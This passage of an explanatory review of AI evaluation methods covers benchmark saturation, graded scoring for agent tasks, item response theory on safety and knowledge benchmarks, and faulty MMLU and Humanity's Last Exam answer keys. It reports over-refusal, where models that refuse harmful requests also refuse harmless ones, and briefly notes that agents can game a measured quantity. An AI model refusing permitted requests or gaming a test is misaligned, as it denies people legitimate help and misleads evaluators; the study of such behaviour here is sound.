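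The size effect is partly built into the index. Because m grows with the number of items, a larger test gets a lower index even when its scores are the same. In the example, increasing the test from 500 items to 8,000 would lower the index from 0.92 to 0.73. More items do help to separate systems, but the study can't show how much of the association comes from this and how much from the formula.

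Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Citation counts did not predict saturation once age was taken into account. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and harder material over changes of format.

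Akhtar and colleagues also report that keeping test questions private did not protect benchmarks from saturation. This is the weakest of their negative results because the final version of the paper includes only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so it could easily miss a substantial benefit. A June version counted 8 and 52 and reached the same conclusion. The result doesn't weaken the separate evidence that models do better on questions they have seen in training.

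In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation can become outdated faster than anyone updates them. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been settled.

### When passing is all that counts

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, usually grade each attempt as pass or fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that many of these benchmarks have stopped separating systems because of this grading, and that the tasks could still separate them. They tested this by re-scoring published runs from eight benchmarks.

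Pass or fail is a coarse grade, so grading errors hide small differences between systems. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, for example, neighbouring agents typically score 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, but the rate at which the tests accept bad solutions varies between agents by about 2 points.

Grading by whether a system matches a reference solution also hides differences among systems that beat it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points, and its official contest score separates the top ten models into three statistically distinct tiers. Dong and colleagues re-graded the same runs by whether they matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and the new grade discarded how far they beat it. Partial credit for runs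 below the median didn't help separate the models.

Some tests measure how well a system did but report only whether it passed. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, asks an agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but reports only whether the time is under a limit. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this type with four models, three times each, and had the tests print the measurements.

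Pass-or-fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all of their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus and 1.3 times for the other two. On a task about recovering a machine learning model, the worst system's median error was more than thirty times the best system's. The six tied agents in the full benchmark's top ten that log their usage also differed by a factor of 7.3 in how much text they processed per run.

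These gaps are large on single tasks but don't add up to a clear overall ranking of the three models. The overall test separated only one of the three tied pairs, Opus and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing runs. Three attempts per task are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

### A graded score

Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps going above the reference. Each task needs a measurable quantity J, such as running time, along with a baseline value and the value that a strong reference solution achieves. A run that fails the validity check gets 0. Otherwise,

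Score = log(J/J_baseline) / log(J_reference/J_baseline)

with a floor of 0 and a limit of 3. Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and an expert has brought it down to 40:

| Agent's running time | Pass or fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Fail | 0.42 |
| 40 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 10 seconds | Pass | 3 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 3 |

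The logarithm gives every halving of the time the same credit and makes the result independent of the unit. The limit stops a few tasks from dominating the average. The expert solution to one SWE-fficiency task is only 0.1% faster than the original program, so any real improvement would earn an enormous score. Without the limit, that task alone would make up a third of the total. The limit does bring back a ceiling, as the last two rows of the table show, but only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench reached it.

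### Harder tests or finer grades

The usual response to a saturated benchmark is a harder one. ALE-Bench allowed a direct comparison of scoring methods, since any pass mark can be applied to its contest scores. Dong and colleagues divided 141 models into those released by the end of 2025 and those released later, then counted how many tiers each scoring method produced in each group's top ten.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
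|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the later models a little, but it made the test useless for nearly all of the earlier ones, so it could not track progress from one generation to the next. The graded score worked for both groups. Many of the later models' release dates are reconstructed, but the result was the same for the 32 with verifiable dates.

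Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment is somewhat unfair to harder tests, because a real new version also brings new tasks, which can reveal abilities the old ones didn't test. For example, grading a query more finely won't show whether an agent that makes it ten times faster can also design a database.

However, the kind of new item matters as well as the number. Liu and colleagues removed the items that all of the top twenty agents on SWE-bench Verified had passed or all had failed. The spread of scores among the top thirty more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the benchmark still could not distinguish any pair of neighbouring agents, because the removed items had never affected those comparisons. The researchers estimate that separating typical neighbours would take about 26,000 more items of the same kind. Far fewer would be enough if systems disagreed on them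 and the disagreements mostly favoured the same system.

Hard items are also the hardest to check, as the physics review shows, and a harder test with a faulty answer key may simply cap scores at a lower level.

Graded scoring is useful in fewer cases than its results on ALE-Bench suggest. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions scored by medals, the pass mark still separated the top models into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity that could be graded. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from three other agent benchmarks. A physics answer or a legal citation is usually either right or wrong. Agents can also game a measured quantity, so the score depends on a strict validity check.

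When a task has a natural quantity to measure, recording it takes little work. Dong and colleagues needed only a line or two of code per task. Recording it can also make it easier to move to a harder test. They split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half, as if one were the successor of the other, and re-ran three reference agents to put both halves on a common scale. This came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy they got by re-running every old model.

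## Looking at single questions with item response theory

An average counts every right answer equally, whether nearly every system gets the question right or only the best do. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate each system's ability together with each question's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Psychologists developed IRT for human exams, and the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, relies on it. Researchers now fit the same models to AI results on knowledge exams, biology tests and safety benchmarks.

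### The two-parameter model

The most common version describes each item with two numbers. The probability that a system answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale on which the average system is usually near 0 and most systems fall between −2 and 2. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases, and a larger a makes the rise steeper.

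In an invented example, Item 1 has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and Item 2 has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. For a system of ability 0 on Item 2, a(θ − b) is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%.

| | Weaker system (θ = 0) | Stronger system (θ = 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (b = 0, a = 0.5) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Item 2 (b = 1, a = 2) | 12% | 88% | 76 points |

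A right answer to Item 2 is much better evidence of high ability than a right answer to Item 1. Suppose an exam has ten items like Item 1 and ten like Item 2, and two systems both score 60%. The first solves four items like Item 1 and eight like Item 2, and the second solves eight like Item 1 and four like Item 2. The abilities that best fit their answers are about 1.5 for the first system and 0.9 for the second. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that systems with equal accuracy can differ in ability in this way, and warns that people misread results when they confuse the two. The ability estimate is more useful for predicting performance on other, harder items, but a company that wants to know how often an assistant will be right on questions like the exam's needs the accuracy.

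### Which items carry information

Item information measures how much an answer narrows down a system's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The term P(1 − P) is largest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly, because the result is then hardest to predict. For a system of ability 1, Item 2 has an information value of 4 × 0.25 = 1, while Item 1 has about 0.06, so it would take about 17 items like Item 1 to provide as much information as one like Item 2.

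Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Estimating this system's ability with a standard error of 0.3 would take 11 or 12 items like Item 2, or about 190 like Item 1.

If every system passes an item, P is close to 1 for all of them and the item's information is close to zero. Its difficulty also cannot be estimated, because any sufficiently low value fits the results equally well. Researchers therefore delete such items before fitting the model.

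### Questions that need several abilities

An item response model with a single ability parameter ranks all systems on one scale. If every item has positive discrimination, a system with higher ability has a better chance of answering each item correctly, whatever its subject. Such a model can't represent a jagged profile, in which one system leads in law and another in chemistry.

Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities and gives each item a separate discrimination for each of them. With two abilities, the formula becomes

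P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−[a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂)]))

An item with a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero mainly tests the first ability. Because the formula adds the terms, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by face or voice, where one can help if the other fails. The assumption fits some tasks poorly, since someone who knows no Greek can't translate a Greek text however good their English is.

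Researchers can test whether an item response model needs more than one ability by hiding some of the results, fitting the model to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 81 AI models' results on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. The best one-ability model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reached 77%, and it predicted better on all five random splits of the data.

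Most of the improvement came from the copyright items. Without them, adding a second ability improved the predictions by only about one percentage point. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing song lyrics or a book chapter depends mainly on what a model memorized in training, and much less on whether it judges the request harmful.

The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. Matching them separately on the three abilities reduced this to one item. Part of the reduction may be artificial, because the researchers estimated the abilities from the same items they were checking.

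### What eight safety benchmarks measure

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether eight safety benchmarks measure the same thing. They gave 192 chat models 5,255 items from these benchmarks, and dropped 188 items that produced no usable answers or the same result for every model. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, counting a response as correct if the benchmark rewards it. This gave each chat model up to eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce the correlations among many scores.

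Among the 134 models with complete results, one dimension explained 47% of the variation in abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%. The researchers call the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider at least two dimensions well established, but the case for the third is weaker.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and they ranked the models almost alike, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

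An average over these benchmarks can therefore count one behaviour twice and partly cancel it with another. Here are two invented models:

| | Refuses harmful requests, test 1 | Refuses harmful requests, test 2 | Answers harmless requests | Average of the three tests | Average of the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 90% | 90% | 40% | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Moderate model | 75% | 75% | 70% | 73.3% | 72.5% |

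The moderate and strict models tie on the three-test average only because it counts refusal twice. If each behaviour counts once, the moderate model leads by 7.5 points, although an evaluator who cares mostly about harmful requests could reasonably prefer the strict one.

Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging makes the average more consistent. After the reversal, a test of 25 items chosen separately for each model reproduced the model ranking on the three refusal benchmarks with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But models raise their reversed average by refusing harmless requests, so it is a poor measure of safety even though it measures strictness well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

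Models with matching abilities can also behave differently. The researchers compared all 8,911 pairs of the 134 models. In 99.5% of pairs, a 40-item ability test could distinguish the two models on at least one benchmark. The models in the other 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about one in five. Of these 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company.

Some of the disagreement is noise. When the researchers asked the same models the same questions again, the grades changed on a median of 2.8% of items on the refusal benchmark Do-Not-Answer. On TruthfulQA, where grading depends on similarity to reference answers, the figure was 25%. If the other benchmarks are about as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for roughly 320 of the 1,052 disagreements. Most of the rest probably reflects lasting differences that the ability estimates leave out.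 The two-parameter model treats these differences as random, so two models with similar ability estimates may still refuse different requests.

### Shorter and adaptive tests

Item information can be used to shorten a benchmark. A fixed short test keeps the items that are most informative across the models' range of abilities. An adaptive test chooses items for each model separately. It starts from a rough ability estimate, gives the model the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate and repeats, so a strong model soon stops getting easy questions.

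Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using three quarters of the models and tested the choices on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings, at 1% to 3% of the cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also recovered full rankings at more than 80% lower cost.

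Choosing questions carefully matters most when a test is very short. With 50 questions, random selection estimated the scores as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Shorter tests work largely because the models in the sample differ widely, and a few random questions are enough to detect wide differences, but separating two close models at the top of a leaderboard is harder.

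A short test can also obscure how models differ in a single domain. The researchers built a 25-item test for the truthfulness dimension, and its ranking of models on TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.73 with the full ranking. When they spread 25 items over all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60. Even an efficient test can only reproduce the benchmark's results, and it doesn't show whether those results predict how a model behaves in use.

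### When a safety score measures reasoning

The eight-benchmark study assumed that each benchmark measures one ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) lets any question depend on more than one. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety, but Ai2 did not include these labels in the analysis. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it.

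Most benchmarks matched their labels, but some safety benchmarks did not. The table shows how strongly benchmark scores correlated with each dimension. The direction of the safety scale is arbitrary, so that column shows only the size of the correlation.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
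| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who did what. A low BBQ score may therefore come from poor reading comprehension. On WMDP, a model scores as safer when it fails to supply dangerous knowledge, which favours models that know little. An evaluator who averages the two as safety scores is combining one that rises with better reasoning and one that falls.

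A single benchmark can also measure more than one ability. WildJailbreak combines 2,000 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that check for excessive refusal. Ai2 found that results on the harmful prompts were related mainly to safety, and results on the harmless ones to general reasoning. The harmless prompts are only 11% of the items, so they barely affect the total score. HarmBench's copyright questions were also much less related to safety than its other questions, as Stewart and colleagues found with a different set of models.

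BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the time whether a model would pass a question when that model's result on the question was withheld, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average benchmark score. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on held-out questions.

Ai2 adds that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. It also warns that developers could misuse item estimates by removing the questions that best expose unsafe models.

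### Models that answer different questions correctly

If a single ability determined benchmark results, the most able model would have the best chance on every question, and switching between models could not raise accuracy. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much switching could raise accuracy. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, mostly of programming but also of medicine, reasoning and factual accuracy. They then estimated the accuracy of an ideal selector that always picks the model with the best chance on each question.

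The ideal selector averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells model routing (sending each query to the model likely to handle it best), so the company has a commercial interest in a large gap. The study does correct for one source of exaggeration. If 21 models each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest would typically get about eight out of ten attempts right, and a naive calculation would put its accuracy at 80%. Fowler and colleagues estimate this effect and subtract it, which lowers the selector's average from 89.4% to 88.8%.

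The study's summary describes the gain as a 54% reduction in errors. That figure averages the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so it gives a lot of weight to nearly saturated tests. An improvement from 97.4% to 99.5% on one Python test counts as an 80% reduction, while one from 35.8% to 49.1% on BigCodeBench counts as 21%. The average error rate across the benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

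The subtitle's claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance is harder to defend. It refers to an 82% reduction in errors when every model attempts each question ten times and a perfect judge picks a correct answer for free. By the study's own figures, that would cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model. Without a perfect judge, a real router has to guess which model will do best, so even 88.8% is an upper limit. The evidence that models fail on different questions is stronger than the evidence that anyone can fully exploit those differences.

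### How far to trust the estimates

IRT has to estimate two numbers for every item. For the eight safety benchmarks, that means estimating more than 10,000 numbers from at most 192 models, while human exams often have thousands of test-takers. To check the effect of having so few models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split theirs into two random halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, another refusal test, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

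Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation methods on simulated data under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed, for example when they were clustered. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook is more optimistic and says that item response models fit AI results well, but it also notes that the choice of AI models affects the ability scale.

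Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, show how much the choice of models matters. Without using IRT, they ranked six models from weakest to strongest, collected 20 answers per model to each item, and flagged items where stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, they flagged 3.8% of items when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% when the models came from several families. Models in one family may differ mainly in size, while models from different developers also have different strengths. An item that looks sound with one group of models can therefore look faulty with another.

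Near-copies cause a related problem. The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen series, and both GPT-4o mini and a dated version of it. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. They can also make a dimension look important only because one developer has many models in the sample.

The names of the dimensions are interpretations too. In the online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say they chose the names by eyeballing the results. Their data give reason to doubt two of them. The truthfulness dimension includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The contextual harm dimension is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only benchmarks the researchers graded by searching responses for particular strings of text, so it may partly reflect the grading method.

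A dimension may reflect something other than an ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports an analysis of a bAbI task meant to test simple deduction about which animals fear which. The items clustered by correct answer, with sheep in one cluster, wolves in another, and mice and cats in a third. The models apparently differed partly in which animals they tended to name.

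These checks need item-level results, which evaluators seldom publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and 11 is far too few for a reliable two-parameter fit.

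## Subject differences inside broad knowledge exams

Results for individual questions are scarce for most benchmarks, but a public leaderboard has recorded thousands of models' answers to MMLU. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and marketing to virology and professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

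### From GPT-3 to 90%

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam partly to find models' blind spots. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3, the strongest OpenAI model at the time, averaged 43.9%. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%, which is about what guessing would give. The average was well above the 34.5% that untrained online workers scored, but it did not reveal the chemistry result.

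Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects involved mathematics or calculation. The model could recite the order of operations in arithmetic, but it calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. It also scored especially low on professional law and on a set of questions about moral judgement.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using real exam results where available and educated guesses elsewhere. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models have since passed 90%. *EduArt* (2026), which introduces an art history test, also puts recent models at around 90% and describes such exams as saturated.

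Subject scores still differ widely for models below the leaders. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a paper about models that keep reasoning when told not to, includes subject scores for two open-weight models from Alibaba.

| Model | Strong subject | Weak subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | US foreign policy, 69% | College chemistry, 26% | 43 points |
| Qwen3-4B | High school biology, 92.6% | Professional law, 44.5% | 48 points |
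| Qwen3-32B | College biology, 98.6% | Professional law, 64.7% | 34 points |

The two Qwen gaps are minimums because they cover only some of the subjects. Even so, the small Qwen model has a wider gap than GPT-3, although its law score matches GPT-3's average. The scoring range limits the gaps of the other two models, because GPT-3's weak subjects were already at the level of guessing and the larger Qwen model's best subject is near 100%. The gap between subjects can therefore widen and then narrow as models improve, even if their underlying ability stays equally uneven.

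The gaps between a model's subject scores also depend on how researchers run it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Qwen3-32B scored from 73.5% to 94.1% in college physics across four ways of running it, while its high school biology score stayed between 94.8% and 95.8%.

Models have long been weak in college chemistry and professional law. Six years after GPT-3, Qwen3-32B scored 67.0% in chemistry and 64.7% in law. Models also do poorly in global facts, which asks for figures such as poverty rates. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that five open-weight models scored between 55% and 65% on it in English, although one of them, Llama 4 Scout, scored 92.7% in US history. All of these models are well behind today's leaders, which probably score higher in their weak subjects.

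### When the answer key is wrong

Models score low in some subjects because the exam has faulty questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each subject, or 5,700 in all. They looked for unclear questions or options, wrong answer keys, and questions with no right answer or more than one. After weighting the results by subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty.

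Faulty questions are very unevenly spread across subjects. The experts found none in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, but found 57 among 100 virology questions. For 33 of those, the official answer was wrong, so someone who knew all of the virology could score at most about 67%. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues re-scored had originally scored 55% to 60%.

Virology has only 166 questions, so its faulty ones make up less than 1% of the exam. They barely affect the average, but they make the subject score unreliable. The table shows how the same ten models scored after Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions.

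| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 checked | Scores on all questions | Scores on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 55–60% | 86–93% |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 84–93% | 92–100% |
| College chemistry | 25 | 53–65% | 64–76% |
| Professional law | 18 | 64–75% | 61–77% |

The models' low virology scores came almost entirely from faults in the exam. Exam faults explain part of the weakness in chemistry and none of it in law, so the low law scores are better evidence of a real gap. However, the law questions are based on US law without stating it, so a model that answers for another jurisdiction will lose marks.

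Many of the faults began when the exam's makers copied questions from their sources. In college chemistry, for example, the last line of a question that ran over several lines could become option A, which pushed out option D. Some judgements about which questions are faulty are also debatable. Three annotators who checked the same questions agreed completely on formal logic, but on virology their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

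Gema and colleagues point out that removing faulty questions changes which model looks best. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to a four-way tie for first. But the new ranking covers only ten models and the 43 sound questions that remain, and the last-place model answered only three fewer correctly than the leaders.

Faulty questions can't explain another of their examples, in which GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound ones. That would mean about 12 mistakes on the full set but 47 on the sound questions alone, so something else must have differed between the two calculations.

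In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the exam during training. But most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one right answer, so a model could also match the key by choosing the right answer that the exam accepts.

### How closely the subjects move together

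A model that is good at one MMLU subject is usually good at the others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions from an archived leaderboard. It left out the "miscellaneous" subject because the questions in it have too little in common.

The remaining 56 subjects range from 91 questions in college physics to 1,534 in professional law, with a median of 173. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is about 5 points with 91 questions and about 1 point with 1,534. A three-point lead in college physics could therefore easily be due to chance, while the same lead in professional law probably reflects a real difference.

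Subjects vary as much in difficulty as in size. More than half of the models solved even the hardest question in marketing and the hardest in high school government and politics. For most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics, more than half of the models answered incorrectly.

Xie and colleagues correlated the models' scores for every pair of subjects. The correlations ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. They then used an item response model to estimate each model's overall ability and its ability in each subject. Ranking the models by professional psychology gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by overall ability. The rank correlation with overall ability was 0.697 for global facts and only 0.442 for college mathematics. Someone choosing a model for college mathematics would learn fairly little from the overall ranking.

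Scores in subjects with few questions are noisier, but that can't fully explain why models rank differently in some subjects than they do overall. US foreign policy has only 99 questions, yet the ranking of models on it had a correlation of 0.985 with the overall ranking. College mathematics is also much harder, so many of the models probably scored close to chance, where the differences between them depend largely on luck.

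The leaderboard data also support the evidence that some answer keys are wrong. In the statistical model, greater ability did not raise the chance of a right answer on 2,589 questions, or 19.6%. On average, only 17.1% of models got these questions right, which is worse than guessing, and stronger models tended to do worse than weaker ones. A wrong key would produce this pattern, because models that choose the right answer are marked wrong. The questions are concentrated in six subjects, four of which (virology, college chemistry, professional law and formal logic) are among the seven with the most faults in Gema and colleagues' check. High school mathematics is also one of the six, although the experts found only one fault there in 100 questions. Tempting wrong options may better explain the results in that subject.

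The study covers 4,272 models but, as with the near-copies in the safety study, they supply far fewer independent profiles. Only about 2% came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest are community variants, made by retraining or merging existing models, and most derive from a few base models. In addition, 17 of the top 20 models belong to a single series whose high scores other leaderboard users had questioned. If the makers trained those models on the exam, the subject scores show how well the models memorized it.

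### Science ability and the rest

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) tested whether MMLU's average combines two different abilities, using results from 1,000 open-weight models and the exam's own division between science and mathematics and all other subjects. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, which is very high but reliably below 1. A statistical model with two abilities also predicted hidden answers better than a model with one.

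Non-science questions make up 78% of the exam, so the average follows non-science ability more closely. The pattern partly held when Paquin and Jain compared equal numbers of science and non-science questions. In 194 of 200 random draws, the non-science ranking was closer to the overall ranking than the science ranking was.

A shortlist based on average scores can leave out models that do better in a particular subject. Of the 50 models with the best averages, 46 were also in the top 50 for non-science questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 for science. Paquin and Jain call this a 22% displacement, because choosing by science scores would have given 11 of the 50 places to other models.

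A 22% displacement is consistent with a correlation of 0.965 because many models score close to the cutoff, where a small change in score is enough to move a model in or out. If both abilities followed a bell curve, that correlation alone would put about 8 of the 50 models with the best averages outside the top 50 for science.

The change in the top 50 is also weak evidence that science is a separate ability. When Paquin and Jain replaced the science questions with an equally large random set, 14.4% of the top 50 changed, or about 7 models. When they used random groups of whole subjects, 22.4% changed, the same as for science. Almost any large group of subjects would therefore change the top 50 about as much. Paquin and Jain accept this and treat the 22% as a problem for people choosing models, not as further proof of two abilities.

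Even that drawback is probably small for most people choosing a model. A displaced model may have dropped only from 45th place to 55th, and the accuracy lost could be tiny. The leaderboard included seven pairs of duplicate models with nearly identical averages, but their science ranks differed by a median of 3 places and by as many as 23.

In 83.5% of cases, a model's science ability was within a quarter of a standard deviation of its non-science ability. The average score is more misleading for a minority of models. Qwen2-72B's science ability, for example, was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-science ability, so someone looking for a science assistant would underrate it by going on its average score.

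The correlation is also high because the 1,000 models differ so much in size, from about 3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) to more than 180 billion. A model that much bigger is better at nearly everything, which pushes the correlation up. But people usually choose among a few models of similar quality. If overall ability varied only a fifth as much among those candidates, while their differences between science and other subjects stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.965 to about 0.52.

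Paquin and Jain go further and argue that MMLU mainly rewards recalling facts over reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured nine features of each question's wording, such as how many steps it involves and how many names it mentions, and these explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Science is also a rough stand-in for reasoning, as they acknowledge, because college biology requires a lot of recall and formal logic requires no science.

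### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, was the first widely used replacement for MMLU. It leaves out trivial questions, favours ones that need reasoning and has more answer options, so a guess is less likely to be right. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

MMLU-Pro has 14 broad subjects, compared with 57 narrower ones in MMLU, so its subject scores are less detailed but also less affected by chance. With an average of about 860 questions per subject, chance moves a score by roughly 1.5 points, compared with 4 or 5 points in a 100-question MMLU subject. But a single chemistry score can't show that a model is fine at school level and poor at college level. Having fewer, broader subjects also tends to shrink the gap between a model's best and worst scores, even if the model hasn't changed, so comparing the gaps on the two exams would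 reveal little about whether ability has become more even.

MMLU's replacement has a more accurate answer key, but it still contains errors. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes an expert review of 120 mistakes by GPT-4o, then the best model on the exam. The reviewers attributed 2% of the mistakes to errors in the exam's annotations and 12% to calculation errors.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam as a much harder successor, with 2,500 questions written by subject experts. They tested submitted questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. This filter keeps an exam difficult, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys.

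Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. If models answer 90% of the other 970 correctly, the filter removes those 873 and keeps 97. It also keeps nearly all of the 30, since a right answer doesn't match a wrong key. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 24% (30 of 127). Phan and colleagues had experts review the questions that passed, but bad questions made up a much larger share of those than of the original submissions.

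Later audits found that many flawed questions had got through, and that the share differs by subject. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. In their own physics review, described earlier, they attributed 86 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 98 failures to the question or its answer key, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model.

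*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower rate for physics, with wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 questions. The two figures measure different things, since the 86 faulty questions out of 202 include some that are ambiguous or omit a necessary assumption. The 99 physics questions also exclude multiple-choice items and those that tested only recall.

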